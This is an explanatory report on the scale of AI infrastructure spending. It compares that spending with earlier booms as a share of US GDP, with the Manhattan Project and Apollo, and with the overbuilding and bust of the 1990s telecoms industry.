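The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, gives the lowest ranking. In *Financing the AI boom* (January 2026), Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees put AI investment at about 1% of US GDP and concluded that this was not particularly large by historical standards. It was similar to the shale boom of the mid-2010s and half the size of the rise in IT investment during the dot-com boom. Japan's commercial property boom in the 1980s and Australia's later mining boom were each more than five times as large relative to their economies.

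Seven months later, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, came to a very different conclusion. Slok (2026) reports in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* that analysts expect the hyperscalers' capex to be about 3% of GDP every year from 2027 to 2029. Telecoms investment peaked at 1.2% of GDP in 2000, and housing investment at 6.6% in 2005.

Van Nieuwerburgh's figure is higher still, at an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. It comes from his central scenario, in which the United States invests $10.3 trillion in AI infrastructure from 2025 to 2032. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) gives his averages for earlier booms as 2.24% for railways between 1870 and 1890 and 1.10% for telecoms between 1996 and 2003.

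| What the estimate counts | Period | Share of US GDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-related data centres, computers and networking in the US | First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% |
| US data centres and factories for chips and other IT equipment | Mid-2025 | 1% |
| Hyperscalers' capex | 2025 | 1.4% |
| All US business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings | Third quarter of 2026 | 2.5% |
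| Hyperscalers' capex | 2027–29 (forecast) | about 3% |
| US data centres, their equipment and their power supply | 2025–32 average (scenario) | 3.63% |
| All US investment in IT, including software | Mid-2025 | 5% |

### Why the GDP figures disagree

Part of the gap comes from comparing money already spent with money that companies may spend later. Slok's 3% is a forecast, and his figure for 2025 is 1.4%, only slightly above the telecoms peak. The 2026 plans equal about 2.5% of a US economy of roughly $32 trillion, or about double the telecoms peak.

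Van Nieuwerburgh's average of 3.63% of GDP requires much more growth. If investment in 2025 and 2026 was close to the hyperscalers' capex, it would have to average about 4.2% of GDP over the remaining six years. The scenario assumes that developers finish 183 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity by 2032, at about $41 billion a gigawatt, and another 117 gigawatts later. It already excludes 227 gigawatts, about 43% of the total, on the assumption that they will never be completed. The estimate has also changed quickly. In a March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh estimated AI at 2.8%, telecoms at 0.8% and railways at 2.4%.

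These shares of GDP also seem to include spending outside the US. Slok's 1.4% for 2025 is about $430 billion, close to the companies' worldwide spending, and some of their data centres are in other countries. Epoch AI assumed that 70% of networking equipment goes into American data centres, in line with where the hyperscalers spend. Applying the same share would reduce the 2026 plans from 2.5% of GDP to about 1.8%, and Slok's 3% to about 2.1%. Both are still above the telecoms peak.

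Company totals also leave out other builders. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, adds SpaceX to the usual five and finds that the six spent at an annual rate of $1 trillion in the third quarter. Anthropic and OpenAI, which mostly rent their computing power, are preparing to build more of their own.

National statistics avoid both problems because they count spending by every business, and only within the United States. However, they do not separate AI from other computing. Klein's 2.5% includes even office laptops. In *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, a note for Epoch AI, Juniewicz (2026) attributes to AI only the spending on computers above its 2015–2022 trend, which gives 0.8%. That is lower than the BIS figure for mid-2025, although it is more recent, because the BIS also counts factories that make chips and other IT equipment.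 The BIS total also relies partly on a rule of thumb, because Aldasoro and colleagues assumed that the equipment inside data centres cost three times as much as their construction. Van Nieuwerburgh's costings put equipment at about two-thirds of the total, or only twice as much as everything else.

The choice of assets matters most in the BIS comparison with the dot-com boom. Aldasoro and colleagues counted investment in computers and software by all kinds of businesses for the 1990s, but only data centres and factories for AI. When they counted all IT investment in both periods, it reached 5% of GDP in mid-2025, above its 2000 peak. Their bulletin supports either ranking, depending on whether the AI boom includes the software and computers that other businesses buy. Klein finds that software spending has stayed on its old trend since ChatGPT came out, which is a reason to leave software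 out of the AI total.

The BIS historical comparison also measures the rise in investment rather than its peak, and the two can rank booms in opposite orders. The housing boom added 2.2 percentage points to a share of GDP that was already above 4%. Slok expects data centres to add 2.5 points between 2023 and 2027, starting from 0.6%. Measured by the rise, AI would be the bigger boom, even though its share of GDP would be less than half of housing's. It would also be faster, at about 0.85 points a year compared with 0.5 for housing between 2002 and 2005.

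Slok estimates that telecoms investment rose by 0.4 percentage points, while the BIS comparison implies a rise of roughly 2 points for the dot-com boom. The figures differ because Slok counts telecoms networks and the BIS counts IT across the whole economy. The rise in AI investment so far lies between the two, as Klein's figure of 2.5% is 1.2 points above the average for 2009 to 2024.

Estimates for the railways vary even more. Robeco's *Intelligent infrastructure* cites a calculation by the research firm Exante Data that railway investment peaked at 6% of US GDP in the 1880s. Van Nieuwerburgh's 2.24% is a 20-year average that includes slumps. He told Brookings that it may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock, and that his historical figures are calculated on different bases. A chart by the fund manager Vanguard, which tracks the rise since each boom began, shows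 railways peaking at about 1.3 points. Comparing Slok's 3%, a forecast peak for AI, with Van Nieuwerburgh's 20-year average for the railways makes AI look larger than a comparison of two peaks would.

Two booms with the same share of GDP can affect the economy differently if one relies more on imports. Suppose a company builds a $1 billion data centre in Ohio, spending $250 million on the building and $750 million on servers from Taiwan. American investment rises by $1 billion, but American output rises by only about $250 million, because statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. Aldasoro and colleagues and the investment firm PIMCO either make this adjustment or warn that it is needed. House building uses mostly local labour and materials, so cutting a dollar of spending on housing reduces American output more than cutting a dollar of spending on imported servers.

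The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026), published in June, compares AI with the canal boom of the 1830s, Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, the electrification boom of the 1920s and the dot-com boom. It divides each year's investment by the level at the low point before the boom, and finds that AI investment resembles the earlier booms in scale and pace. This comparison is more worrying than the one in the January bulletin, but the method makes booms that start small look larger. An industry that grows from 0.1% of GDP to 0.4% has quadrupled, while one that grows from 3% to 6% has only doubled, despite adding ten times as much. With the same method, Slok's GDP shares show AI investment growing to 5.2 times its 2023 level by 2027, while telecoms and housing each reached only about 1.5 times their starting points.

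### The booms side by side

Spending as a share of GDP is the best guide to how a bust would affect the economy, and on that measure AI has passed telecoms but remains far below housing. The ratio of spending to operating cash flow is more useful for judging the companies, and it has worsened the most in 2026. In the table, a dash means none of the studies above provides a figure.

| Boom | Capex over operating cash flow | Capex over depreciation | Share of US GDP | Rise in share of US GDP |
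| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 92% forecast for 2026; above 100% in the third quarter | Above earlier peaks | 2.5% in the third quarter of 2026; about 3% forecast for 2027–29 | 1.2 points so far; 2.5 points forecast for 2023–27 |
| Telecoms and dot-com | Below 92% | Below AI | Telecoms: 1.2% in 2000, 1.10% average for 1996–2003 | Telecoms: 0.4 points; all IT: about 2 points |
| Shale | Above 100% at Continental Resources in 2014 | — | — | About 1 point |
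| Housing, 2000s | — | — | 6.6% in 2005 | 2.2 points |
| Railways, 19th century | — | — | 2.24% average for 1870–90; 6% at the 1880s peak | About 1.3 points |

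## What does the Manhattan Project comparison show?

The four companies' $130.65 billion of capital spending in one quarter was more than three times the Manhattan Project's cost after adjusting only for inflation, as The New York Times reported. But the American economy was far smaller in the 1940s, so as a share of GDP, the whole project cost about twice as much as that quarter's spending.

### What the project cost

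The project ran from 1942 to 1946. The Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the cost at $2.2 billion in the dollars of the time. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which draws on Stephen Schwartz's book *Atomic Audit*, gives $1.89 billion up to the end of 1945. By August 1945, the project had built four bombs. The Army tested one in New Mexico, dropped two on Japan and never used the fourth.

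Most of the money went on factories. Wellerstein (2013), a historian of nuclear weapons, calculated in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that about 80% paid for the plants that made uranium and plutonium for the bombs, and only 4% went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed them. One uranium plant in Tennessee, K-25, cost $512 million. The project's accounts also separate "plant" from "operations" without defining either, but Wellerstein thinks "plant" probably means construction and other one-off costs. It came to $1.38 billion, or 73% of the total, so most of the spending was what a company would call capital spending. In that respect, the project resembles a data-centre buildout more than its reputation as a scientific project suggests.

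The Manhattan Project is famous for what it achieved, and it is a smaller benchmark for spending than its fame implies. It was not especially expensive by wartime standards. In 1996 dollars, Brookings puts its cost at $21.6 billion, compared with $31.5 billion for all other bombs, mines and grenades, $64 billion for tanks and about $3.3 trillion for the entire American war effort.

### Adjusting for prices

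The usual way to convert an old cost into today's money is to adjust it for the rise in consumer prices. The official consumer price index averaged 17.6 in 1944, the year Brookings says the project spent the most, and was 330.2 in March 2026, according to US Inflation Calculator, so prices were 18.8 times as high. The $1.89 billion cost is therefore about $35 billion in March 2026 dollars, and the four companies spent 3.7 times that amount in the first quarter. If the original cost was $2.2 billion, the adjusted figure is $41 billion and the companies spent 3.2 times as much.

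The consumer price index tracks the prices of things like food and rent, which are a poor guide to the cost of a uranium plant. The Congressional Research Service instead used prices across the whole economy, and Wellerstein used labour costs because most of the work was construction. The table shows their results, originally in 2008 and 2012 dollars, converted to March 2026 dollars using the consumer price index.

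| Estimate of the project's cost | March 2026 dollars | First-quarter capex as a multiple |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brookings, $1.89 billion, consumer prices | $35 billion | 3.7 |
| Congressional Research Service, $2.2 billion, consumer prices | $41 billion | 3.2 |
| Congressional Research Service, $22 billion in 2008 dollars | $34 billion | 3.9 |
| Wellerstein, $30 billion in 2012 dollars | $43 billion | 3.0 |
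| Brookings, $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars | $45 billion | 2.9 |

"More than three times" is a fair summary of these results, though two of the five are borderline. The multiple would be higher if the comparison covered only capital spending, because the Manhattan Project's total includes running costs and the companies' capex does not. The project spent $1.38 billion on plant, or $26 billion in today's consumer prices, which is about a fifth of what the four companies spent.

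### Adjusting for the size of the economy

American GDP was $209.2 billion in the 1944 fiscal year, according to the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*, so $1.89 billion was 0.9% of that year's GDP. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* series puts 2025 GDP at $30.8 trillion, and the same share of that is $278 billion. By this method, the four companies' first-quarter spending was slightly less than half the cost of the Manhattan Project.

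The figure depends on the cost estimate and the year's GDP used. Scaling $1.89 billion by GDP growth since calendar 1945 gives $255 billion. Scaling $2.2 billion by growth from the average GDP of fiscal years 1942 to 1946 gives $346 billion. Even spending on plant alone comes to about $203 billion, so the project is larger than the quarter by all three measures.

This comparison sets a project that took several years against three months of spending. The four companies spent roughly $305 billion in the first half of 2026, which is more than the project's figure of $278 billion. Their plans for the full year are about 2.6 times the project's figure.

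Using the project's peak year avoids the mismatch in time. The Congressional Research Service finds that spending reached 0.4% of GDP that year. The same share of today's GDP would be $123 billion, and the four companies spent more than that in the first quarter alone. At that pace, they would have spent $523 billion in a year, or 1.7% of GDP, more than four times the project's peak share.

The Congressional Research Service dates the peak to 1946 and Brookings to 1944. The earlier date is more likely, because the two totals leave only about $300 million for 1946. The difference matters little, since the sum that was 0.4% of GDP in 1946 would have been about 0.43% in 1944. For a while, the project spent faster than the yearly figure suggests. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives a rate of $100 million a month by mid-1944, or almost 0.6% of GDP at an annual rate. That is still about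 a third of the companies' 1.7%.

### Why the methods disagree

Since 1944, US consumer prices have risen about 19-fold, while GDP in dollars has risen about 147-fold. The difference is real growth. The country now produces roughly eight times as much because its population has more than doubled and each person produces more. Converting the Manhattan Project's cost to today's dollars by share of GDP therefore gives a figure about eight times as large as converting it by prices.

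The same thing happens with a family budget. Suppose a family earning $2,500 in 1944 spent $250, or 10% of its income, on a holiday. Adjusted for consumer prices, the holiday would cost about $4,700 today. If the grandchildren earn $150,000, that is about 3% of their income. A holiday that took 10% would cost them $15,000.

Adjusting for prices shows how much the money could buy. The four companies' spending in one quarter could buy far more goods and services than the Manhattan Project's whole budget could. Share of GDP better measures how much of its output a country gave up for a project. By that standard, the project was bigger than the first quarter's AI spending but smaller than the companies' plans for all of 2026. The peak-year share measures how much of the economy a project took up at one time, which affects whether it could find enough workers and materials.

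Even the share of GDP leaves out what else the country was doing. The St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020) finds that defence took more than 40% of GDP in 1943 and 1944. The Manhattan Project's 0.4% was therefore about a hundredth of defence spending, but the project had to compete with the rest for steel, engineers and electricity. A peacetime economy can usually spare 0.4% of its output more easily.

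### Apollo and other public programmes

TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* (2026) compares the nearly $1.6 trillion invested in AI since 2013 with the inflation-adjusted costs of the Manhattan Project ($36 billion) and the Apollo Moon programme ($250–300 billion). It concludes that AI has cost more than those two and the International Space Station combined. The AI total covers worldwide investment over more than a decade, so it is much broader than the four companies' capital spending.

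The Congressional Research Service puts Apollo's cost at $19.4 billion between 1960 and 1973. That is about $198 billion in today's consumer prices, adjusting from 1966, when annual funding peaked. The Service cites another NASA estimate of $25.4 billion, or about $259 billion today, and explains that some analysts include later missions that reused Apollo spacecraft. TechRadar's higher range may reflect a broader definition of the programme.

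| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years | 1942–46 | 1960–73 |
| Cost at the time | $1.89–2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
| In today's consumer prices | $35–41 billion | $198 billion |
| Same share of GDP today, whole project | $278 billion | $793 billion |
| Same share of GDP today, peak year | $123 billion | $123 billion |

The four companies plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, more than three and a half times Apollo's cost in today's consumer prices. As a share of GDP, Apollo cost slightly more than those plans, but over 14 years. TechRadar's conclusion probably still holds when spending is compared as a share of GDP, but by a much smaller margin, because the Manhattan Project and Apollo together then come to almost $1.1 trillion instead of around $300 billion.

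Federal research on energy technology is a less famous comparison. The Congressional Research Service puts the cost of this research from 1974 to 2008 at $118 billion in 2008 dollars, or about $181 billion in today's dollars. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Roytburg compared the nearly $700 billion the companies then planned to spend in 2026 with what the US government spends on Medicare, its health insurance programme for older people. Both sums are recent, so the comparison needs no adjustment for inflation or growth. But it overstates the AI plans relative to Medicare, whose total spending, including the part covered by members' premiums, passed $1 trillion in 2023. Medicare also pays mainly for treatment that patients use straight away, while the companies are buying assets they expect to earn money for years.

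### Government projects had no sales to make

The main objection to comparing AI with the Manhattan Project or Apollo is that neither project had to make money. The Congressional Research Service raised a similar objection in 2009, when some politicians wanted a "Manhattan Project" for energy. The government was the customer for both the bomb and the Moon landing, so the projects succeeded if the technology worked. New energy technology would also have to sell to private buyers at a price that covered its cost.

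Congress set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to support large fuel projects that companies considered too risky. Oil prices then fell, which made alternatives to oil harder to sell, and the programme closed in 1986. The Congressional Research Service also blames environmental problems, poor administration and a lack of support from the Reagan administration. A fall in oil prices would not have made the atomic bomb a failure. AI data centres are closer to the fuel plants in that their owners need paying customers.

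The Manhattan Project's managers did not need a commercial return, so they could build more than they expected to use. They did not know which method of making bomb material would work, so they paid for several at once. One group of plants enriched uranium in three ways, while reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, made plutonium. The managers also built heavy-water plants in case the graphite in the Hanford reactors did not work well, but barely used the heavy water during the war. To save time, they skipped the usual small trial plants. In the summer of 1944, K-25, one of the uranium plants, was at risk of becoming useless because engineers had not yet made a suitable barrier for separating the uranium.

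These extra plants were insurance in a race to build a bomb before Germany. A second method could be worth its whole cost even if the first one worked, because nobody could know in advance which would fail. A business can also buy such insurance, but it has to recover the cost from customers or accept a lower return.

The government could also absorb a nearly 15-fold rise in costs. The original estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and the final bill was $2.2 billion over a period two years longer. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service describes as essentially a blank cheque, while knowing almost nothing about the project. A company would need much higher sales to justify such an increase. The Manhattan Project had no sales, so it has no capex-to-revenue ratio to compare with Big Tech's 40%.

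The Manhattan Project comparison conveys the scale of AI spending but cannot show whether the companies are building too much. The first quarter's spending would equal 3.7 Manhattan Projects, adjusted for consumer prices, whether the new data centres earned back twice their cost or stood empty. The telecoms and shale booms are better precedents for judging overbuilding because their companies also had to recover their costs from customers.

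## How did telecoms firms build too much in the 1990s?

Capital spending by listed American telecoms companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, about two-fifths of the industry's revenue, then fell to $49 billion in 2002. Congress had opened the market to new firms, investors readily funded them, and many carriers planned for internet traffic to grow more than tenfold a year when it was only doubling. Meanwhile, engineers learned to send far more data down each fibre, so the country needed much less new cable than the carriers laid.

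### New firms and easy money

Before 1996, most Americans could buy local phone service from only one company, usually one of the "Baby Bells", the regional companies created by the break-up of AT&T. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 let other firms compete for those customers and required the Baby Bells to lease parts of their networks to these competitors. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, date the start of the boom to 1997. They argue that the new law and rapid technical change made the market's future very uncertain, and that forecasts turned out to be badly wrong.

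In *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*, Doms sorted listed telecoms companies into five groups and found that all five, including the Baby Bells and the mobile networks, spent more in 2000 than in 1997. Long-haul carriers, which ran fibre-optic cable between cities, increased their spending the most and later cut it the most. The new local carriers cut their spending by nearly 80% between 2000 and 2002.

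New carriers had too few customers to pay for a network out of earnings, so they sold shares and bonds, and for several years they found buyers easily. Kevin O'Hara, a co-founder of the long-haul carrier Level 3, remembered banks and stock investors throwing money at the company, which was spending about $110 million a week on its network, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025). At that rate, the young company would spend $5.7 billion a year, almost 5% of what all listed carriers spent in 2000.

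Debt made the new carriers fragile. A carrier that borrows $1 billion at 10% owes $100 million a year in interest from the start, even if its cables carry no traffic. Shareholders can wait for customers to arrive, but lenders can force a company into bankruptcy if it misses a payment.

### Twenty networks into Chicago

In 1990, about five long-haul carriers served Chicago. By the end of the boom, Chicago and Minneapolis each had twenty, Kansas City had fifteen and St. Louis had fourteen. Across the country, fibre routes grew from 143,000 miles in 1996 to 320,000 in 2000. In Washington, D.C., a telecoms consultant told Gerena that each company was laying fibre "next to what was put there last month". The trenches disrupted the city so much that the mayor temporarily banned new ones.

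Doms compares the rush to build to a patent race, in which the firm that finishes first takes most of the reward. If the traffic between two cities can support only three networks, a firm that expects to be among the first three to finish has a good reason to build. But if twenty firms expect this, seventeen are wrong, although each may have had a sensible plan when it started.

Carriers also had an incentive to build large networks. One network that reaches twenty cities is worth more than two separate networks that reach ten each, because it can carry traffic between any two of the twenty. Carriers that entered the market therefore tended to build national networks. The number of companies with more than 10,000 route miles of fibre rose from four in 1990 to ten in 2000.

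However, the counts may overstate the duplication. Carriers often swapped or leased capacity on one another's cables, so two companies that both served Chicago might have shared a trench. Marciniak cites a 2011 study by Hogendorn, who separated these swaps and leases from the routes carriers physically owned and found less excess entry into the market than the headline figures suggested.

### Traffic "doubling every hundred days"

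The industry's most influential forecast was that internet traffic doubled every three or four months. In the best-known version, it doubled every hundred days, which is 12.5-fold growth in a year.

This was true for a short time. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) found in *Growth of the Internet* that US internet traffic doubled every three or four months in 1995 and 1996, when the public first came online in large numbers. From 1997, it doubled about once a year, as it had in the early 1990s. Both men worked at AT&T Labs, the research arm of one of the biggest carriers. The table compares their estimates with what traffic would have been if it had kept doubling every hundred days.

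| December | Traffic on US internet backbones, terabytes a month | If it had doubled every 100 days from 1996 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

These estimates are rough because no one measured the whole internet after the mid-1990s, and Coffman and Odlyzko use "doubling" for any growth between 70% and 150% a year. But even 150% growth is only a 2.5-fold increase, a fifth of what the hundred-day rule implied. A forecast made in 1996 using that rule would have been more than a thousand times too high by the end of 2000.

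Simple arithmetic was enough to check the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. A well-measured part of the internet carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. If that traffic had doubled every three months, it would have reached 250 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000. About 150 million Americans were online by then, and each would have had to receive 5 megabits a second, day and night. Most online homes had dial-up modems, which could receive only about a hundredth of that.

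In *off-topic*, a message to a network engineers' mailing list, Odlyzko (2010) traced the spread of the claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. The US Department of Commerce published the estimate in a paper in April 1998. It attributed the estimate to UUNET, which ran one of the largest internet backbones, but had taken it from another company's report. Between 1998 and 2000, UUNET's own statements were mostly about its network's capacity, which it said doubled every four months. At the end of 2000, a senior UUNET engineer wrote that traffic was doubling once a year while capacity grew eightfold. People who confused the two could easily have thought that traffic was growing as fast as capacity.

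In March 2000, the chairman of the London Internet Exchange, where networks connect to pass traffic to one another, said its traffic doubled about every hundred days. Odlyzko, in *Internet growth myths*, checked the exchange's own published statistics and found that doubling had taken roughly twice as long. According to Laser Focus World, WorldCom, the long-distance company that owned UUNET, was still claiming in 2000 that traffic doubled every three months.

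A related belief was that users would quickly fill any capacity a carrier installed. When Britain's academic network, JANET, doubled the capacity of its link to the United States in May 1998, it issued a press release describing brisk use of the new capacity as evidence of pent-up demand. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily figures and found that traffic had risen by less than a third. On weekdays, the link went from almost 60% full to about 35% full.

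### More data down each fibre

A fibre carries data as pulses of light, and its capacity depends on the equipment at each end. Before 1996, that equipment could send only one channel, or wavelength of light, down each fibre. Dense wavelength-division multiplexing sends many channels at once, each at a slightly different wavelength. Doms reports that the best systems had eight channels and a total capacity of 20 gigabits a second in 1996, and 160 channels and 400 gigabits a second in 2000. Capacity per fibre therefore grew 20-fold in four years, or about 111% a year, slightly faster than internet traffic.

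A hypothetical carrier has 20 gigabits a second of traffic between two cities in 1996, exactly enough to fill one fibre, and always buys the latest equipment. The table shows how many fibres it needs if traffic doubles every year, and how many it would need if traffic doubled every hundred days.

| Year | Traffic, gigabits a second | Capacity of one fibre | Fibres needed | Fibres needed on the hundred-day forecast |
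| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1996 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 1997 | 40 | 42 | 1 | 6 |
| 1998 | 80 | 89 | 1 | 36 |
| 1999 | 160 | 189 | 1 | 210 |
| 2000 | 320 | 400 | 1 | 1,242 |

Traffic grows 16-fold, but the carrier never needs a second fibre. If it had believed the forecast that traffic would double every hundred days, it would have wanted more than a thousand fibres, even after allowing for better equipment.

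In *What caused the telecom crash*, Odlyzko estimates that between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the length of long-distance fibre in the United States grew fivefold and the capacity of each fibre grew 100-fold. The network's potential capacity therefore grew 500-fold, while demand only quadrupled. To use all of that capacity, carriers would have had to buy the equipment to light every fibre. Doms, covering slightly different years, estimates that the capacity of each fibre grew only 20-fold. With that figure, potential capacity would have grown 100-fold, still 25 times as much as demand.

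Demand grew only fourfold because the internet was still a small part of the network. At the end of 1997, it used about 10% of long-distance bandwidth and was growing by 100% a year. Phone calls used 45% and were growing by 10%, while private lines and other business data services used the remaining 45% and were growing by 40%. At those rates, internet traffic grows 16-fold in four years, business data 3.8-fold and phone calls 1.5-fold, so total traffic grows fourfold. Odlyzko says the industry overestimated the internet's growth and applied the inflated rate to the entire network.

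Anyone who believed the hundred-day claim would have thought all this building too little. If the claim had been right, internet traffic would have grown about 25,000-fold in those four years. Even if it started as only a tenth of all network traffic, total demand would have grown 2,500-fold, five times as much as potential capacity did.

### How much of the fibre was in use?

A common estimate is that carriers were using about 3% of their fibre after the crash. One version, 2.7% in 2002, came up in a mailing-list discussion that Odlyzko joined (*The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, 2023). Tunguz (2025), in *Circular Financing*, gives a far lower figure, less than 0.002%. The two probably measure different things. The 3% is the share of fibres that carriers had connected to equipment and were using. Tunguz's figure seems to compare traffic with the most that the fibre could ever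 carry, because he also says that speeds on it could rise 60,000-fold, and one part in 60,000 is 0.0017%.

The low share does not show that carriers wasted 97% of their money, because most of the cost of a new route is digging the trench, and extra fibre is cheap while the trench is open. A carrier that expected to need ten fibres eventually could reasonably lay a hundred to avoid digging again. Many carriers also laid four pipes in a trench and pulled fibre through only one, leaving the other three for newer fibre later.

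Traffic figures give better evidence of a glut. According to *Traffic Growth and Network Spending*, the busiest internet route in the United States, between New York and Washington, had a capacity of about 140 gigabits a second in mid-2002. A single fibre with good equipment could carry 800 gigabits a second, so one of the many competing companies could have carried all the route's traffic on less than a fifth of one fibre.

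With so much spare capacity, prices were bound to fall. Once a cable is in the ground, its owner gains from selling capacity at any price above the cost of running it, even if that price never repays the cost of laying it. When twenty carriers are in that position, each has a reason to undercut the others.

### Loans from equipment makers

Equipment makers kept the boom going by lending customers the money to buy their equipment. This practice, called vendor financing, has returned in a different form in the AI buildout. Lucent, the largest American maker of telecoms equipment, told investors that it often had to provide or arrange long-term financing for customers to win a contract. By September 2000, it had agreed to lend customers up to $6.7 billion and to guarantee another $1.4 billion of their debts (Redfield, 2001, *Lucent Technologies Research Report*). Tunguz reports that Lucent's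 Canadian rival Nortel had extended $3.1 billion in customer loans, of which $1.4 billion was outstanding, and that Cisco had promised $2.4 billion.

Lucent had committed $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees to its customers, about 24% of its annual revenue. Customers had used only about $2.1 billion of this, so Lucent had less at risk at the time than the total suggests. But a customer is most likely to use a supplier's credit when nobody else will lend to it. Other lenders pulled back in early 2001, and by September customers had used $3.0 billion.

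Vendor financing makes sales look healthier than they are. Suppose a supplier spends $60 million making equipment, sells it for $100 million and lends the customer the whole price. The profit margin is 40%, which was about normal for Lucent before the crash. The supplier reports $40 million of profit straight away, although it has received no money. That profit is real if the customer repays the loan. But if the customer goes bankrupt and the supplier gets back only $15 million, it has lost $45 million, as well as a buyer for next year's equipment.

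Lucent lost money on its loans to customers and also lost sales. Lucent Technologies (2002) reported that by September 2001 it had set aside $2.1 billion to cover expected losses on the $3.0 billion that customers had borrowed. A year later, customers owed $1.1 billion, and Lucent expected to lose about $950 million of it, or 86%. Over the two years, it charged $3.5 billion against profit for bad debts, mostly from customer financing. Its revenue fell by 26% in the 2001 fiscal year and by another 42% in 2002, to less than half its 2000 level.

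Tech Monitor described Lucent as the most aggressive lender among the suppliers that sought new carriers as customers. Its most expensive failure was the carrier Winstar. Lucent had agreed to lend Winstar up to $2 billion and gave it several extensions when it could not pay. When Lucent refused a final $90 million, Winstar filed for bankruptcy, and Lucent wrote off $700 million, according to Tunguz.

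The danger was hard to see even for people who read the accounts. In January 2001, Redfield, an accountant, quoted Lucent's customer commitments and thought they looked fine at first glance. He rated the shares a strong long-term buy for investors who could tolerate risk.

### The bust

The bust began in 2000 and quickly cut off the new carriers' funding. Tunguz counts 47 bankruptcies among the new local carriers between 2000 and 2003. Global Crossing, which had built undersea cables, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and WorldCom followed in July with what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Level 3 survived, but its shares lost 95% of their value.

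Worldwide, the industry had built up more than $1 trillion of debt, and its shares lost $4 trillion in value, according to Noam (2006). Bondholders' losses varied with what was left to sell or reorganise. WorldCom still had a large business. Its bondholders received 35.7 cents for each dollar they were owed, in bonds and shares of the reorganised company, and its shareholders received nothing.

Networks with fewer customers sold for much less. American companies sold more than $30 billion of international networks to foreign buyers for $4 billion between 2000 and 2004, or about 13 cents on the dollar, according to an OECD estimate cited by the Australian website Caslon. One European network, which supposedly carried a quarter of the continent's internet traffic, was worth $1.7 billion in 2000. The carrier KPNQwest bought it in 2002 and collapsed the same year.

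The bust also hurt the wider economy. Michael Powell, then chairman of the FCC, said in 2002 that the industry had lost nearly 500,000 jobs. Business investment in computers, software and communications equipment added about three-quarters of a percentage point to American economic growth in each year from 1998 to 2000, but subtracted 0.4 points in 2001. Doms estimates that telecoms companies accounted for more than two-thirds of the fall in this investment in 2001 and nearly all of the fall in 2002. He had to assume how carriers divided their budgets, but under other assumptions they still accounted for a disproportionate share of the declines.

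Doms found little sign that businesses outside telecoms and the dot-com companies had bought too much technology. American workers' output per hour grew by more than 4% a year between the end of 2000 and the end of 2003, which would be surprising if companies had bought many computers they didn't need. Even so, overbuilding in telecoms was enough to reduce investment nationwide.

### Fraud and honest error

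Several of the companies that failed had published false accounts, but the fraud that WorldCom first admitted to came too late to have caused the boom. WorldCom recorded fees that it paid to use other carriers' lines as capital expenditure, which spread the cost over many years and made its profits look higher. The first $3.8 billion of false entries that it admitted to dated from 2001 and early 2002, after the industry's spending had peaked.

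The SEC (2005), the US securities regulator, alleged that at the height of the boom Lucent employees falsified documents and hid side agreements with customers, and that an officer of Winstar helped disguise one of these deals. According to Tunguz, the regulator accused Lucent of misreporting $1.15 billion of revenue in its 2000 fiscal year. That was about 3% of its revenue, whereas its sales fell 57% over the next two years. False accounts made the companies look stronger and may have helped them raise money for longer, but most of the equipment and cable was real, and so was the money carriers spent on it.

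Global Crossing is the clearest case of honest error. Odlyzko, whom lawyers consulted in litigation after the crash, learned that the company's original plan correctly assumed that traffic would double every year. The company intended to sell cheap transatlantic capacity to new carriers that the established phone companies would otherwise overcharge. Its managers wrongly thought that rivals would struggle to get undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits, and competitors who expected much faster traffic growth soon laid cables of their own. Global Crossing's expansion into networks on land added to its troubles, and its accounting tricks came later, as competition grew.

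Much of the industry's behaviour fell between fraud and honest error. Executives who repeated the hundred-day claim may have believed it, but they had little reason to check a number that helped them raise money. Odlyzko, quoted by IEEE ComSoc, saw "a strong element of self interest" in how companies ignored warning signs.

### Traffic grew while investors lost

Internet traffic kept growing after the bubble burst. It roughly quadrupled between the end of 2000 and the end of 2002, from 20,000–35,000 terabytes a month to 80,000–140,000, while listed carriers cut their capital spending by 60%. Total revenue from telecoms services also kept rising after the crash, according to Odlyzko, because growth in mobile phones and data made up for the decline in long-distance calls. But equipment sales, which depended on carriers continuing to expand, collapsed.

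More traffic did not bring in much more money. Coffman and Odlyzko estimate that American internet providers earned less than $25 billion from connecting customers in 2000, compared with around $300 billion for the whole phone industry. Mobile phone companies earned about $49 billion from calls that amounted to 1,500 terabytes a month, less than a tenth of internet traffic. People paid far more per unit of data for a phone call than for a web page, so a carrier could fill its cables with internet traffic and still not earn enough to repay its debts.

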